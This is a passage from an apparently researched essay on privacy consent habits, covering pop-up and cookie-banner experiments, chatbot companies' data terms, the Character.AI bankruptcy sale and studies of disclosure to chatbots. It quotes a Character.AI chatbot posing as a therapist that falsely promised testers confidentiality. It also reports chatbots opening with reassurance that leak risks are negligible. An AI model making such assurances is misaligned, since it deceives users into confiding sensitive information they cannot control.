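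|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 28 | 58 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 | 58 | 44 |
| 20 | 21 | 15 | 55 | 37 |

The more often people had seen an ordinary dialog, the less attention they paid to it and the faster they got through it. In the replication, the median time spent on the last pop-up before the change was 9.3 seconds for people who saw only one and 2.0 seconds for those who saw twenty. Because the researchers decided how many pop-ups each person saw, differences between people cannot easily explain the decline. This is much better evidence of learning than the field experiment provides, although the learning took place over minutes, not years.

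However, 72 per cent of people in the replication missed the message even after a single pop-up, and repetition raised that share only to 85 per cent. They may have already learned to ignore pop-ups after years of seeing them, or they may have been hurrying because they were instructed to answer as many items as possible. The "no" button also didn't work until the message changed, so people learned during the experiment that they could not refuse, much as they do from licence agreements.

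Changing the stimulus is the usual check for habituation, and it works with warnings too. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people became more alert when a warning's design changed, and less alert again when the old design returned. Busse and colleagues describe brain-imaging studies by Anderson, Vance and others, who found that activity in visual areas drops as people see the same warning again, and that varying the warning's appearance reduces this drop.

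### When a wrong click costs money

People lost very little by clicking wrongly in the pop-up experiments, so they may have been saving their attention for something that mattered. Busse and colleagues tested this in a larger study of 1,236 people. Each pop-up appeared in front of an inspirational quotation and named who had signed it. Participants were supposed to open quotations signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an unknown signature. Others were offered no bonus. Both buttons worked throughout.

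The bonus lowered the rate of wrong clicks by 12 percentage points at 2.5 cents and by 14 points at 10 cents. Seeing twenty pop-ups before the first unknown signature, rather than one, raised the rate by 16 points, while seeing three made no clear difference. Making people move the mouse across the signature cancelled almost all of the effect of the twenty pop-ups. The researchers' best-fitting statistical model did not include any tendency for money to weaken the effect of repetition. It seems that people with a bonus at stake were more careful overall but still grew less careful with repetition.

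Repetition alone does not explain the 16 points. Busse and colleagues made unknown signatures rarer for people who had seen more practice pop-ups, to keep warnings about as frequent as they had been during practice. After one practice pop-up, about half of the remaining messages had an unknown signature, whereas after twenty only a few of the 41 did. People may have been inattentive because they had seen so many harmless messages, or because they had little reason to expect a harmful one, and outside the laboratory both are usually true.

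People who lost a larger bonus on their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards, but the correlation was weak (0.13). Selection may explain part of it, since people who had built up a large bonus before their first mistake were perhaps more careful to begin with.

Participants who clicked wrongly saw their bonus drop to zero immediately. Busse and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people learn better from a mistake when its consequences follow quickly. Money therefore reduced carelessness when people saw the consequences of a mistake immediately, which hardly ever happens with personal data.

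### Cookie banners in ordinary browsing

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, studied consent during everyday browsing. They recruited 563 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that showed the researchers' own cookie banners and, where it could, passed people's choices on to the websites. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension chose one of six banner designs at random.

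When the banner openly offered options to accept, reject or adjust cookies, people accepted all cookies on 65 per cent of visits to assigned sites and 61 per cent of visits in ordinary browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu cut rejections from 24 to about 6 per cent on assigned sites, and from 14 to about 5 per cent in ordinary browsing. Hiding "accept all" cut acceptance by more than 40 percentage points. Moving "accept all" to the top or greying out the other buttons raised acceptance by less than 4 percentage points.

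In ordinary browsing, when "accept all" was hidden, most of the people who would have clicked it closed the banner instead of looking for it. This suggests that they mainly wanted the banner out of the way. But they also took the site into account. They were less likely to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites than on shopping sites, and more likely to accept them on sites they knew.

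About 52 per cent also thought that closing a banner rejected cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance. These people could be consenting to tracking while trying to refuse it, which their misunderstanding would explain without habituation or resignation.

The researchers also tested whether frequent banners tire people. During the week of ordinary browsing, half of the participants saw a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choices. Participants closed the banner more often in ordinary browsing than on the assigned sites (22 per cent against 8 per cent with the neutral design). The assigned sites always came first, so growing fatigue could explain this difference, but the comparison of the two groups makes it more likely that people were busy with something else.

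This is modest evidence against the idea that each extra notice strengthens the reflex. Everyone had just seen about 20 banners on the assigned sites, which was enough to cause a large loss of attention in the pop-up experiments, so participants may have had little attention left to lose. The median participant also saw banners on only 15 more sites that week. People can also pay less attention to a banner without changing what they click.

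Europeans have had far more practice with consent banners, because European law requires websites to ask for consent to tracking cookies and American federal law does not. Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), a revised version of the study, adds a survey of Europeans and of a separate American sample. Their attitudes to privacy and preferences about banners were similar to those of the original participants. Years of banners do not seem to have made Europeans care much less about privacy, although a survey of attitudes cannot show how carefully people read banners.

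### Asking more often or asking once

In a talk called *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011), Rainer Böhme argued that attention is scarce, and that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for everyone else who needs it. A website that adds a trivial notice makes people slightly less likely to read an important one elsewhere, but suffers almost none of the harm itself. Böhme and the economist Jens Grossklags concluded that designers should leave only the most important decisions to users.

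The laboratory evidence supports this better than the week of cookie banners does. It also suggests that people tune out notices more slowly if they have to do something before they can agree. But the mouse movement that held people's attention in 2014 held it less well in 2019, when the share who noticed the change fell from 55 to 37 per cent over twenty pop-ups. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which 293 parents of young children reviewed a privacy policy in one of six designs and then took a quiz on it. The more structured and slowly paced designs took parents longer. Parents might accept this for one important decision about a child, but probably not for every website they visit. A single session also cannot show whether they would still read as carefully the tenth time.

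Better design can prevent some mistakes. In an experiment with 150 university students, Machuletz and Böhme added a highlighted "select all" button to a consent dialog. Students who saw it accepted cookies for more purposes and were worse at remembering what they had chosen. When the researchers reminded them of their choice, they regretted it more often than the control group did. This is some evidence that people do not endorse what they agree to by reflex. But the button had these effects in a single exposure, so the students needn't have learned anything.

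The alternative is to ask once, through a browser setting that applies to every site. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing. At 53 sites a week, that is about six and a half minutes, or roughly $4 at the average American wage. They estimated that the best possible banner would be worth $0.60 a week more to each user than current American practice, and that correcting people's beliefs about closing the banner would add $0.20. Replacing banners with a browser setting would add another $3.70, mostly in saved time. About 62 per cent of participants said they would prefer such a setting.

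The estimate of time saved is fairly secure, but the researchers' conclusion about the best banner assumes that clicks reveal what people want. They concluded that closing the banner should count as acceptance, because most people accept cookies when they have a free choice. If people click "accept" out of habit, the researchers counted that habit as a preference and based their recommended default on it.

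People don't see a single setting often enough to get used to it. A chatbot's training setting has the same advantage over a privacy panel that appears in the chat window every day. But relying on a single setting makes the design of that one screen far more important. A browser that hid the "reject" button would affect its users' choices on every site they visited, while a website that hides it affects only its own visitors.

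## Chatbot data terms and what users are told

Chatbot companies mostly ask once for permission to use conversations, in a settings screen or a pop-up about new terms. They disclose in their policies that they store conversations, let staff read some of them and train models on them. Google advises people not to tell its chatbot anything confidential. So if users come to see confiding in a chatbot as normal, they probably don't learn it from the terms, which is consistent with a hidden curriculum. However, many users know little about the terms, and some may confide because they misunderstand what happens to their data, not because they have grown less cautious.

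### What can happen to a message

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his antidepressants and hasn't told his wife. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares what the companies behind five chatbots tell users about how they handle such messages. The chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor, used policies, help pages and screens that he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. These show what the companies allow themselves to do with ordinary consumer accounts, which may be more than they actually do, and some terms may have changed since.

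The message first goes into the man's chat history. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the company may also store what he said about his medication and use it in later answers. When he asks a month later why he is sleeping badly, he may get better advice because he disclosed it. He can see this benefit for himself, whereas shoppers rarely know what earned them a discount, so memory could teach people to disclose effectively. In ChatGPT, he can keep a message out of both his history and the chatbot's memory by using a temporary chat.

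All five companies allow employees or contractors to read users' messages, for reasons such as investigating misuse. Google and Anthropic first detach the conversation from the user's account, but its contents may still identify the user. Users usually can't find out whether anyone has read their messages. Google gives the most direct warning, telling people on its privacy page not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The other companies mostly cover the subject in their policies and help pages.

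The company may also train future models on the message unless he has opted out. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their chat history. In Gemini, the setting that stops training also stops Google from saving chats, so people who want to return to a conversation have a reason to leave it on. Even after he opts out, the company may train on a whole conversation if he rates one of ChatGPT's or Grok's replies in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Since January 2026, the terms of X, the social network through which many people use Grok, have also given it a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose".

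In principle, a model trained on the message could repeat it to someone else. Christakis describes an experiment in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. But they could start from known passages of the book, while a stranger looking for the man's message would have nothing similar. There appear to be few publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots leaking private conversations this way. The copies the company keeps are probably a bigger risk to him.

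Deleting the conversation removes most of these copies. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but if its safety software has flagged a chat, it can keep the chat for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. Once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Deleting chats or opting out can't reliably remove what a model has already learned.

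While a copy exists, other people may be able to demand it. Christakis lists lawsuits and government orders among the ways chats can leave the company. If the man and his wife were fighting over custody of their children, her lawyer might ask for his chats. Nothing like medical confidentiality protects what he typed, though he might expect the same privacy he gets from his doctor.

| Service, February 2026 | Trains on chats by default | What users lose by opting out | How long it may keep reviewed or flagged chats |
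|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing stated | No clear period |
| Gemini | Yes, while it saves chats | Saved chats | 3 years |
| Claude | Yes | No features | 2 years (scores: 7 years) |
| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated | No clear period |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it, default unclear | Unclear | No clear period |

By Martin's definition, a lesson stops being hidden once learners can easily find out about it. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can easily find out that the companies train on chats, but they would have much more trouble learning when staff read those chats. DeepSeek's users would struggle even to find the opt-out.

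Users could also ask the chatbot. On 23 February, Christakis asked all five how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other people. Every reply began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or leaving out the most original ideas. Someone who reads only the first lines will be reassured, even though, as Christakis acknowledges, chatbots are unreliable sources on their own makers' practices.

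### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless users sent feedback about them. This had set it apart from its competitors, as heise's *Opt-out required* points out. On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company was "giving users the choice" to let it train on their conversations. New users would choose at signup, and existing users in a pop-up.

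The pop-up contained a switch labelled "Help improve Claude". It was on by default, so anyone who accepted the new terms without changing it also agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, therefore described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* advised people who objected to turn the switch off before they clicked "Accept". Early reports gave users until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic's page now gives 8 October. After the deadline, people had to choose before they could go on using Claude.

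The choice also determined how long Anthropic would keep the data. The period rose from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training and stayed at 30 days for those who refused. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed. Anthropic promised not to train future models on conversations that users deleted. It said the data would help it build better models and detect scams and abuse. The change did not apply to business, government or education accounts.

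Anthropic was more open about this than if it had only edited its privacy policy, and Christakis considers its opt-out one of the more visible ones. But the pop-up put an optional choice on the same screen as compulsory terms. Böhme and Köpsell found that people were more likely to consent when a dialog looked like a licence agreement, and someone who mistook this pop-up for one could easily have agreed to five years of storage by reflex. Others will have left the switch on because they wanted to help or didn't mind. Separating these groups would require data on how long people spent on the pop-up and whether they stood by their choice when reminded of it.

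The change could also have been used to test whether data terms affect disclosure. If people had confided in Claude because Anthropic didn't train on their chats, those who now allowed training should have become more guarded. If they shared as much as before, the old policy probably had little effect on how much they disclosed.

Anthropic was adopting an existing norm. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) summarizes a study in which Jennifer King and colleagues compared the terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked subpolicies and help pages accessible from the chat window. All six companies trained on users' chats by default, and not all let users opt out. Some kept the data indefinitely. Companies with many products also routinely combined chats with other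 information, such as searches and purchases.

King and colleagues want companies to train on chats only if users actively agree. They also object to the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes people feel guilty about refusing. Companies can reply that chats are valuable for improving their models and that few people would bother to opt in. But companies generally train on business customers' chats only if those customers opt in, so they can offer chatbots on those terms.

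### What users know about the terms

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it.

About 76 per cent had heard that companies might train on chats, but only 40 per cent had heard that staff might read them. While 29 per cent knew that they could opt out of training, 7 per cent had opted out. On average, they had taken 1.4 of the eight privacy precautions on the researchers' list. The most common was deleting their chat history, which 31 per cent had done.

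Many of them misunderstood what these precautions achieve. About 36 per cent thought that opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from their data, and just over half thought that deleting their chats would eventually do so. About three-quarters thought that the company would immediately and permanently erase deleted chats, but OpenAI, whose chatbot nearly all of them had used, normally keeps deleted chats for 30 days.

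Even so, they were selective. When the researchers asked what they would share if it were relevant to the task, some 93 per cent were not at all willing to give their bank details, compared with 21 per cent for their health and medical history. About 27 per cent had removed sensitive information from prompts. A few complained that this made the replies less useful, and one called them "too generic". That experience could teach them to disclose more, even if they never became less worried about privacy.

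About 74 per cent of participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about training, the lowest level of concern for any of the ten practices and risks in the survey. They were more concerned about what companies might do with the information. When the researchers described a company selling insights from someone's health questions to advertisers, 52 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of concern.

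This suggests that many users would accept training if they knew about it, which counts against the complaint that it exploits them. But some of the unconcerned users believed that they could later remove their data from the model. The researchers didn't correct these beliefs and ask again, so it is hard to say how many would still be unconcerned if they knew the facts. Christakis also cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45 per cent of Americans thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29 per cent accepted its use for training. That survey covered the general public, and people may object more to storing health information than to training on chats.

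### Why people use chatbots despite their worries

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults. Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Pew had changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. This probably makes the rise look smaller than it was, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user only under the 2024 wording. Seventy-one per cent expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent expected it to become more secure.

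Pew gives no earlier figure for this worry, so we can't tell whether it has grown along with use. The question was also about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of hackers or scams rather than what they type into a chatbot. But some worried people do use chatbots. Even if every non-user shared the worry, non-users would account for only 51 of the 71 percentage points. The other 20 points must come from users, so at least two-fifths of users expect AI to make their data less secure.

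*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a survey of 267 American users, 61 per cent of whom were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable with sharing personal information. If users became habituated, their worry should fade as they used chatbots more, but those who had used them for more than three years were less comfortable than newer users. People who used chatbots several times a day were about as comfortable as those who rarely did, after the researchers allowed for other differences. The frequent users were also more likely to say that they would review their privacy settings.

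This evidence against habituation is weak, however. The researchers recruited participants through social media and friends, and only 35 had more than three years' experience. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so those 35 were very early adopters, who may have known more about the technology and worried more about it from the start. Frequent users may also differ from occasional ones in ways the survey didn't measure.

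Selection could also hide habituation or be mistaken for it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 54 per cent of non-users said concern about their personal information was a major reason they don't use chatbots. If the most worried people never start, users will be less worried than non-users on average, even if chatbots change no one's attitudes.

Some users are resigned, as most of Turow's respondents were about marketing data. One of the British participants felt that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". But Malki and colleagues found this kind of cynicism or distrust in only 14 of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions. More might have expressed it if the researchers had asked directly, as Turow did. The distrust also led some people to share less, whereas resignation in Turow's sense usually means giving in.

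Others deliberately traded privacy for benefits. One British participant wrote that "the user pays the price of privacy" in return for convenience. Chatbots offer more to weigh against privacy worries than a supermarket discount does. In the Pew survey, 42 per cent of users got medical advice from chatbots and 20 per cent got emotional support, and about six in ten thought that chatbots made them more productive. For most users, a judgement that the benefits are worth it, though often poorly informed, explains these results better than habituation or resignation does. It would also explain why people readily discuss their health, which a chatbot may be able to help with, but not their bank details, which it seldom needs.

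### The sale of Character.AI

People weighing a chatbot's benefits against its risks may not consider what happens to their conversations if the company fails. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its business. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a Justice Department official, 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted a privacy ombudsman to tell the court whether the company could sell user data, and under what conditions. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

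By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale. They estimated that the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They also objected that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A company might mean only that it won't sell data to advertisers or data brokers, and still reserve the right to transfer the data if it sells the whole business, but few users would understand the promise that way. All five companies in Christakis's study make some version of the same promise, so the dispute could recur if one of them failed.

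Some users may have received an even more explicit assurance. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a reply from a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Someone who confided because of this false statement wouldn't have needed months of use to become less cautious. The lesson that confiding is safe could still be part of a hidden curriculum, because the reply contradicts the company's position on what it may do with chats.

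Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the company, and it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The states had set nine conditions for handling user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard sale contract. Rijo (2026) explained in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the agreement with Smirks and Pangs required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, and that its promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

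Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. The new owner will keep the service running, and users' information will move with it so that they can still open their accounts and old chats. The transfer excludes the accounts and associated data of users under 18. This presumably depends on the company knowing who is under 18, so the chats of children who gave a false age could still be transferred.

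Continued access benefits people who want to keep talking to their characters, but the buyer will also receive the conversations of people who stopped using the service long ago and may have forgotten what they wrote. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. State regulators still oppose it, but Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

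## A five-day experiment on daily conversations with a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) questioned the same 992 people on five consecutive days, each time after a conversation with a chatbot. Participants revealed slightly more about themselves each day, and by the end they found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. The experiment is some evidence that a chatbot's memory encourages disclosure. It is weaker evidence that repeated use does so, because every participant used a chatbot and the topics seem to have become more personal over the five days.

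### Three chatbots and five conversations

The Google DeepMind researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, health, income, politics and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first kept nothing between sessions, the second received a summary of what the person had told it on previous days, and the third received a summary of their questionnaire answers.

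Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes asking the chatbot for advice about their relationships, on a topic the researchers had set, and then answered questions. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis covers only people who finished, so warier people dropping out cannot explain the daily changes.

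The researchers counted disclosures by having Google's Gemini model split people's messages into statements and pick out those that revealed the person's feelings, opinions, experiences or personal facts. On 65 test messages, Gemini's counts differed from those of two human raters about as much as the raters' counts differed from each other, or slightly more.

The researchers registered their main questions and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select the best-looking results. They did not register the counts of disclosures or the questions about what is acceptable as outcomes, so those results are exploratory.

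### Small changes from day to day

The table shows how much each measure changed for people whose chatbot had neither a memory nor survey data. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures to show how near they felt to the chatbot. The five sessions have four intervals between them.

| Measure | Scale | Change per session | Over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 7 pictures | +0.15 | +0.60 |
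| Today's conversation was intimate or deep | 7 points | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| The chatbot is competent | 11 points | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| I would act on today's advice | 7 points | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Disclosures counted by Gemini | Number | +0.156 | +0.62 |

None of these changes is likely to be due to chance, but all are small. Disclosures rose by 0.156 per session when the chatbot had no memory and by 0.252 when it did, or about 0.6 and 1.0 from the first day to the last. The groups averaged 3.04 disclosures without memory and 3.34 with it, so if the increase was steady, the first group went from about 2.7 to 3.4 and the second from about 2.8 to 3.8. A person's count on a given day typically differed from the statistical model's prediction by about 1.2, so a rise of 0.6 would be hard to notice in any individual.

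Much of what Gemini counted was not very private, either. Its instructions listed "That movie is terrible" as an example of an opinion to count. The differences that Akbulut and colleagues report between the four types imply that people whose chatbot had no memory disclosed about 1.8 opinions, 0.9 personal experiences, 0.3 feelings and 0.1 facts per conversation. The researchers did not report which types became more common during the week, so the extra disclosures could be painful memories or mild opinions. Three disclosures also seems low for a 15-minute conversation about one's relationships. Gemini may have missed some, or the figure may be an average per message, in which case the increase over a whole conversation would be larger.

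The rise in perceived competence and in willingness to act on advice is relevant to whether users learn to defer to chatbots. People may have become less critical, or they may have found the advice useful and been right to trust it more. Relationship advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers to determine which explanation is right, and people may not follow advice they say they would follow.

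### A larger change in what people find acceptable

Participants rated four statements about what is acceptable for people to do with AI, once before the first session and again after the last. They apparently used a seven-point scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". Approval rose by 0.744 points for sharing intimate information, 0.468 for having friendships with AI, 0.447 for seeking emotional support and 0.17 for seeking advice.

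The study's question about intimate information comes closest to the first alleged lesson, that telling an assistant private things is normal. It was about people and AI in general, whereas the daily questions were about one chatbot. The rise was similar in all three groups, so it did not depend on what information the chatbot had about the person.

Individual changes varied a lot around the average. The average's standard error of 0.0444 implies that they had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (0.0444 × √992), nearly twice the average change, so many people must have kept their original view or become less accepting.

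### What memory and survey data changed

Participants rated the chatbots with memory or survey data as far more tailored to them than the plain one. But neither kind of data had a significant effect on closeness, how intimate people thought their conversations were, or how creepy they found the chatbot. Nor did it make them more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. They could easily have missed smaller effects.

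The main exception was that disclosures rose faster when the chatbot had memory. This comparison is the best causal evidence in the study because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and gave every group the same topics and pay. The evidence is still not very strong, because the difference in how fast disclosures rose was one of many exploratory results, and the difference in the groups' averages over the whole week narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences, in about equal numbers.

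People with the memory chatbot did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the other participants did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people with the memory chatbot may have shared more without realising it. But sharing a few extra opinions would not necessarily make a conversation feel more intimate, so their ratings may have been accurate.

Even if memory does encourage disclosure, people may be responding to changes in the chatbot without learning to be less careful. Someone who gets a relevant follow-up question on Thursday has a better reason to answer in detail than they had on Monday. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have erased the chatbot's memory before the last session and checked whether people still disclosed as much.

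Personalisation may also put people off at first. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with survey data. The researchers suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon, but this cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot knew nothing about them on the first day. As the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, the memory chatbot had different instructions from the plain one, and these may explain the gap. Willingness rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, but only by 0.05 points per session, which would close about half of the gap by the last day.

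### Regret and impossible paperclips

After the fifth session, participants said whether sharing information with the chatbot had been the right decision, whether they regretted it and whether they would do it again. Neither memory nor survey data made a significant difference to their answers. Since the researchers asked only once, the answers cannot show whether regret grew or faded during the week.

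After the experiment, the researchers explained its purpose, advised everyone to check the privacy settings of commercial chatbots and offered to delete participants' data. They report deleting one person's data on request. This indirectly suggests that few participants were alarmed by what they had shared, but they had shared it with researchers who promised confidentiality. They might feel differently about a company that keeps their conversations for years.

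The experiment tested overreliance with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, expecting 10 cents for each workable idea, and could copy from 20 AI suggestions. Half of the suggestions were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. People with a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. Some of these were not strictly impossible, since a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle. Everyone took the test only once, after five days of conversations, so the result cannot show whether the conversations had made anyone less careful.

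### Other explanations for the changes

Comparing the three groups shows the effect of adding memory and survey data to a chatbot, but not the effect of the chatbot itself, because every group used one. Writing about one's relationships for five days might make anyone more open, even in a private notebook. A good comparison group would have kept a journal on the same topics and answered the same questions, without using a chatbot. If that group's approval of sharing intimate information with AI had also risen by 0.7 points, the chatbot conversations would not explain the increase.

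The topics are a more specific problem. Akbulut and colleagues list them in this order:

1. The elements of a healthy relationship, as a blueprint for a future one.
2. How the person gives and receives affection.
3. Their boundaries with someone in their life.
4. A time when someone hurt them.
5. A difficult conversation that they need to have.

The researchers number the topics as daily prompts and do not mention varying the order. If everyone discussed ideals on the first day and an old injury on the fourth, we would expect more disclosure later in the week even from people whose caution had not changed. We would also expect the conversations to feel more intimate, and perhaps closeness to increase. Rotating the topics so that each came first for a fifth of the participants would have solved this. The order matters less for the before-and-after questions about what is acceptable, although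 ending the week with more personal topics could have affected those answers too.

Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They might have felt foolish saying that people shouldn't confide in a chatbot after being paid to do it for five days. But they did not give higher ratings to everything. Their ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat all week. Approval of seeking advice from AI, the stated purpose of the sessions, also rose least, though it may have had little room to rise if most people already approved.

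The pay affects participants' behaviour as well as their answers. They earned $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for completing the study, and had to keep talking for at least 15 minutes, whereas someone who felt uneasy at home could close the window. They had also just given the researchers their income, health history and politics, so people who dislike sharing such things had probably stayed away. The results were much the same after the researchers adjusted for how often people used other chatbots, but many participants were presumably used to chatbots already, so the first session was not their first encounter with AI.

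It is also unclear whether the effects carry over to other settings. The researchers say that people who used the plain and memory chatbots became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But their figures compare comfort with the chatbot and comfort with humans after the study, adjusted for earlier ratings. Greater comfort with the chatbot would produce the same pattern even if people felt no differently about asking humans. The chatbot question also changed between ratings, from chatbots such as ChatGPT in general to the one participants had just used.

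### Growing closer or growing less cautious

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, offers a reason besides habituation why people might open up with repetition. It holds that people become close by gradually telling each other more. They cover more topics, give each more time and detail (breadth), and share more intimate information (depth). They continue as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Two people who discuss films when they first meet may discuss their parents' divorces a month later because each has learned that the other listens well, and not necessarily because they have grown careless.

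If social penetration theory applies to chatbots, people should disclose more after rewarding conversations and less after disappointing ones. If habituation is responsible, the number of conversations should matter more than their quality. In the DeepMind experiment, closeness and disclosure rose together, as social penetration theory predicts, but the researchers did not test whether one led to the other. They asked about creepiness only at the end, so they could not see whether any unease had faded.

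A smaller study comes closer to separating the two. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice assistant with a memory in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. The students' comfort with discussing a wide range of topics and personal matters rose by 0.081 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points from the first session to the last. The conversations were open-ended, so a fixed list of topics cannot explain the rise.

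The researchers compared each student's sessions with that student's own average. Students felt more comfortable disclosing personal information the next time if they had enjoyed a session more than usual or felt that the assistant remembered and understood them. This fits social penetration theory better than an effect of repetition alone would. One student said that after the assistant forgot their cat's name, they stopped trying to build a relationship with it and started treating the conversations as speaking practice.

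However, the students' sense of familiarity with the assistant did not grow, which fits poorly with a theory in which disclosure and closeness develop together. Sumida and colleagues tested 20 links between one session and the next, so one or two could have appeared by chance. Every student also had the same assistant, so someone in a good mood for a few days might both feel remembered and be more willing to talk. The DeepMind experiment avoids this last problem because it assigned the memory at random. Both studies link memory to greater openness, and each makes up for a weakness in the other.

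### Four weeks with a new chatbot

People who already confide in one chatbot may need little time to confide in another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and had them chat once a week with a plain chatbot called Study Bot, which kept their earlier chats. The study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the fourth.

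Participants had previously rated, on a seven-point scale, how intimately they disclosed to their own companions. Their ratings for Study Bot were 0.96 points lower in the first week and 1.01 lower in the second, then 0.80 and 0.54 lower. These weekly figures show the ratings converging, although Hwang and colleagues label the measure as having diverged over time. Dropout may explain some of the change, if the people who left were those who had least to say to Study Bot.

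Participants who thought highly of their own companions also tended to think highly of Study Bot from the beginning, which Hwang and colleagues call a carry-over effect. This could be the kind of carry-over that a hidden curriculum requires, at least from one chatbot to another. But some people may trust chatbots for reasons that predate their use of either one, and some give high ratings to everything.

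In all three experiments with repeated sessions, people were more open at the end than at the beginning. This happened even though the topics were fixed in one study and free in the others, and even though one chatbot in the DeepMind experiment had no memory. The order of topics is therefore less likely to explain all of the DeepMind result. The studies also share some weaknesses: none had a group without a chatbot, and all relied on volunteers who knew that researchers were interested in their relationship with a chatbot.

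### Habits and personal questions

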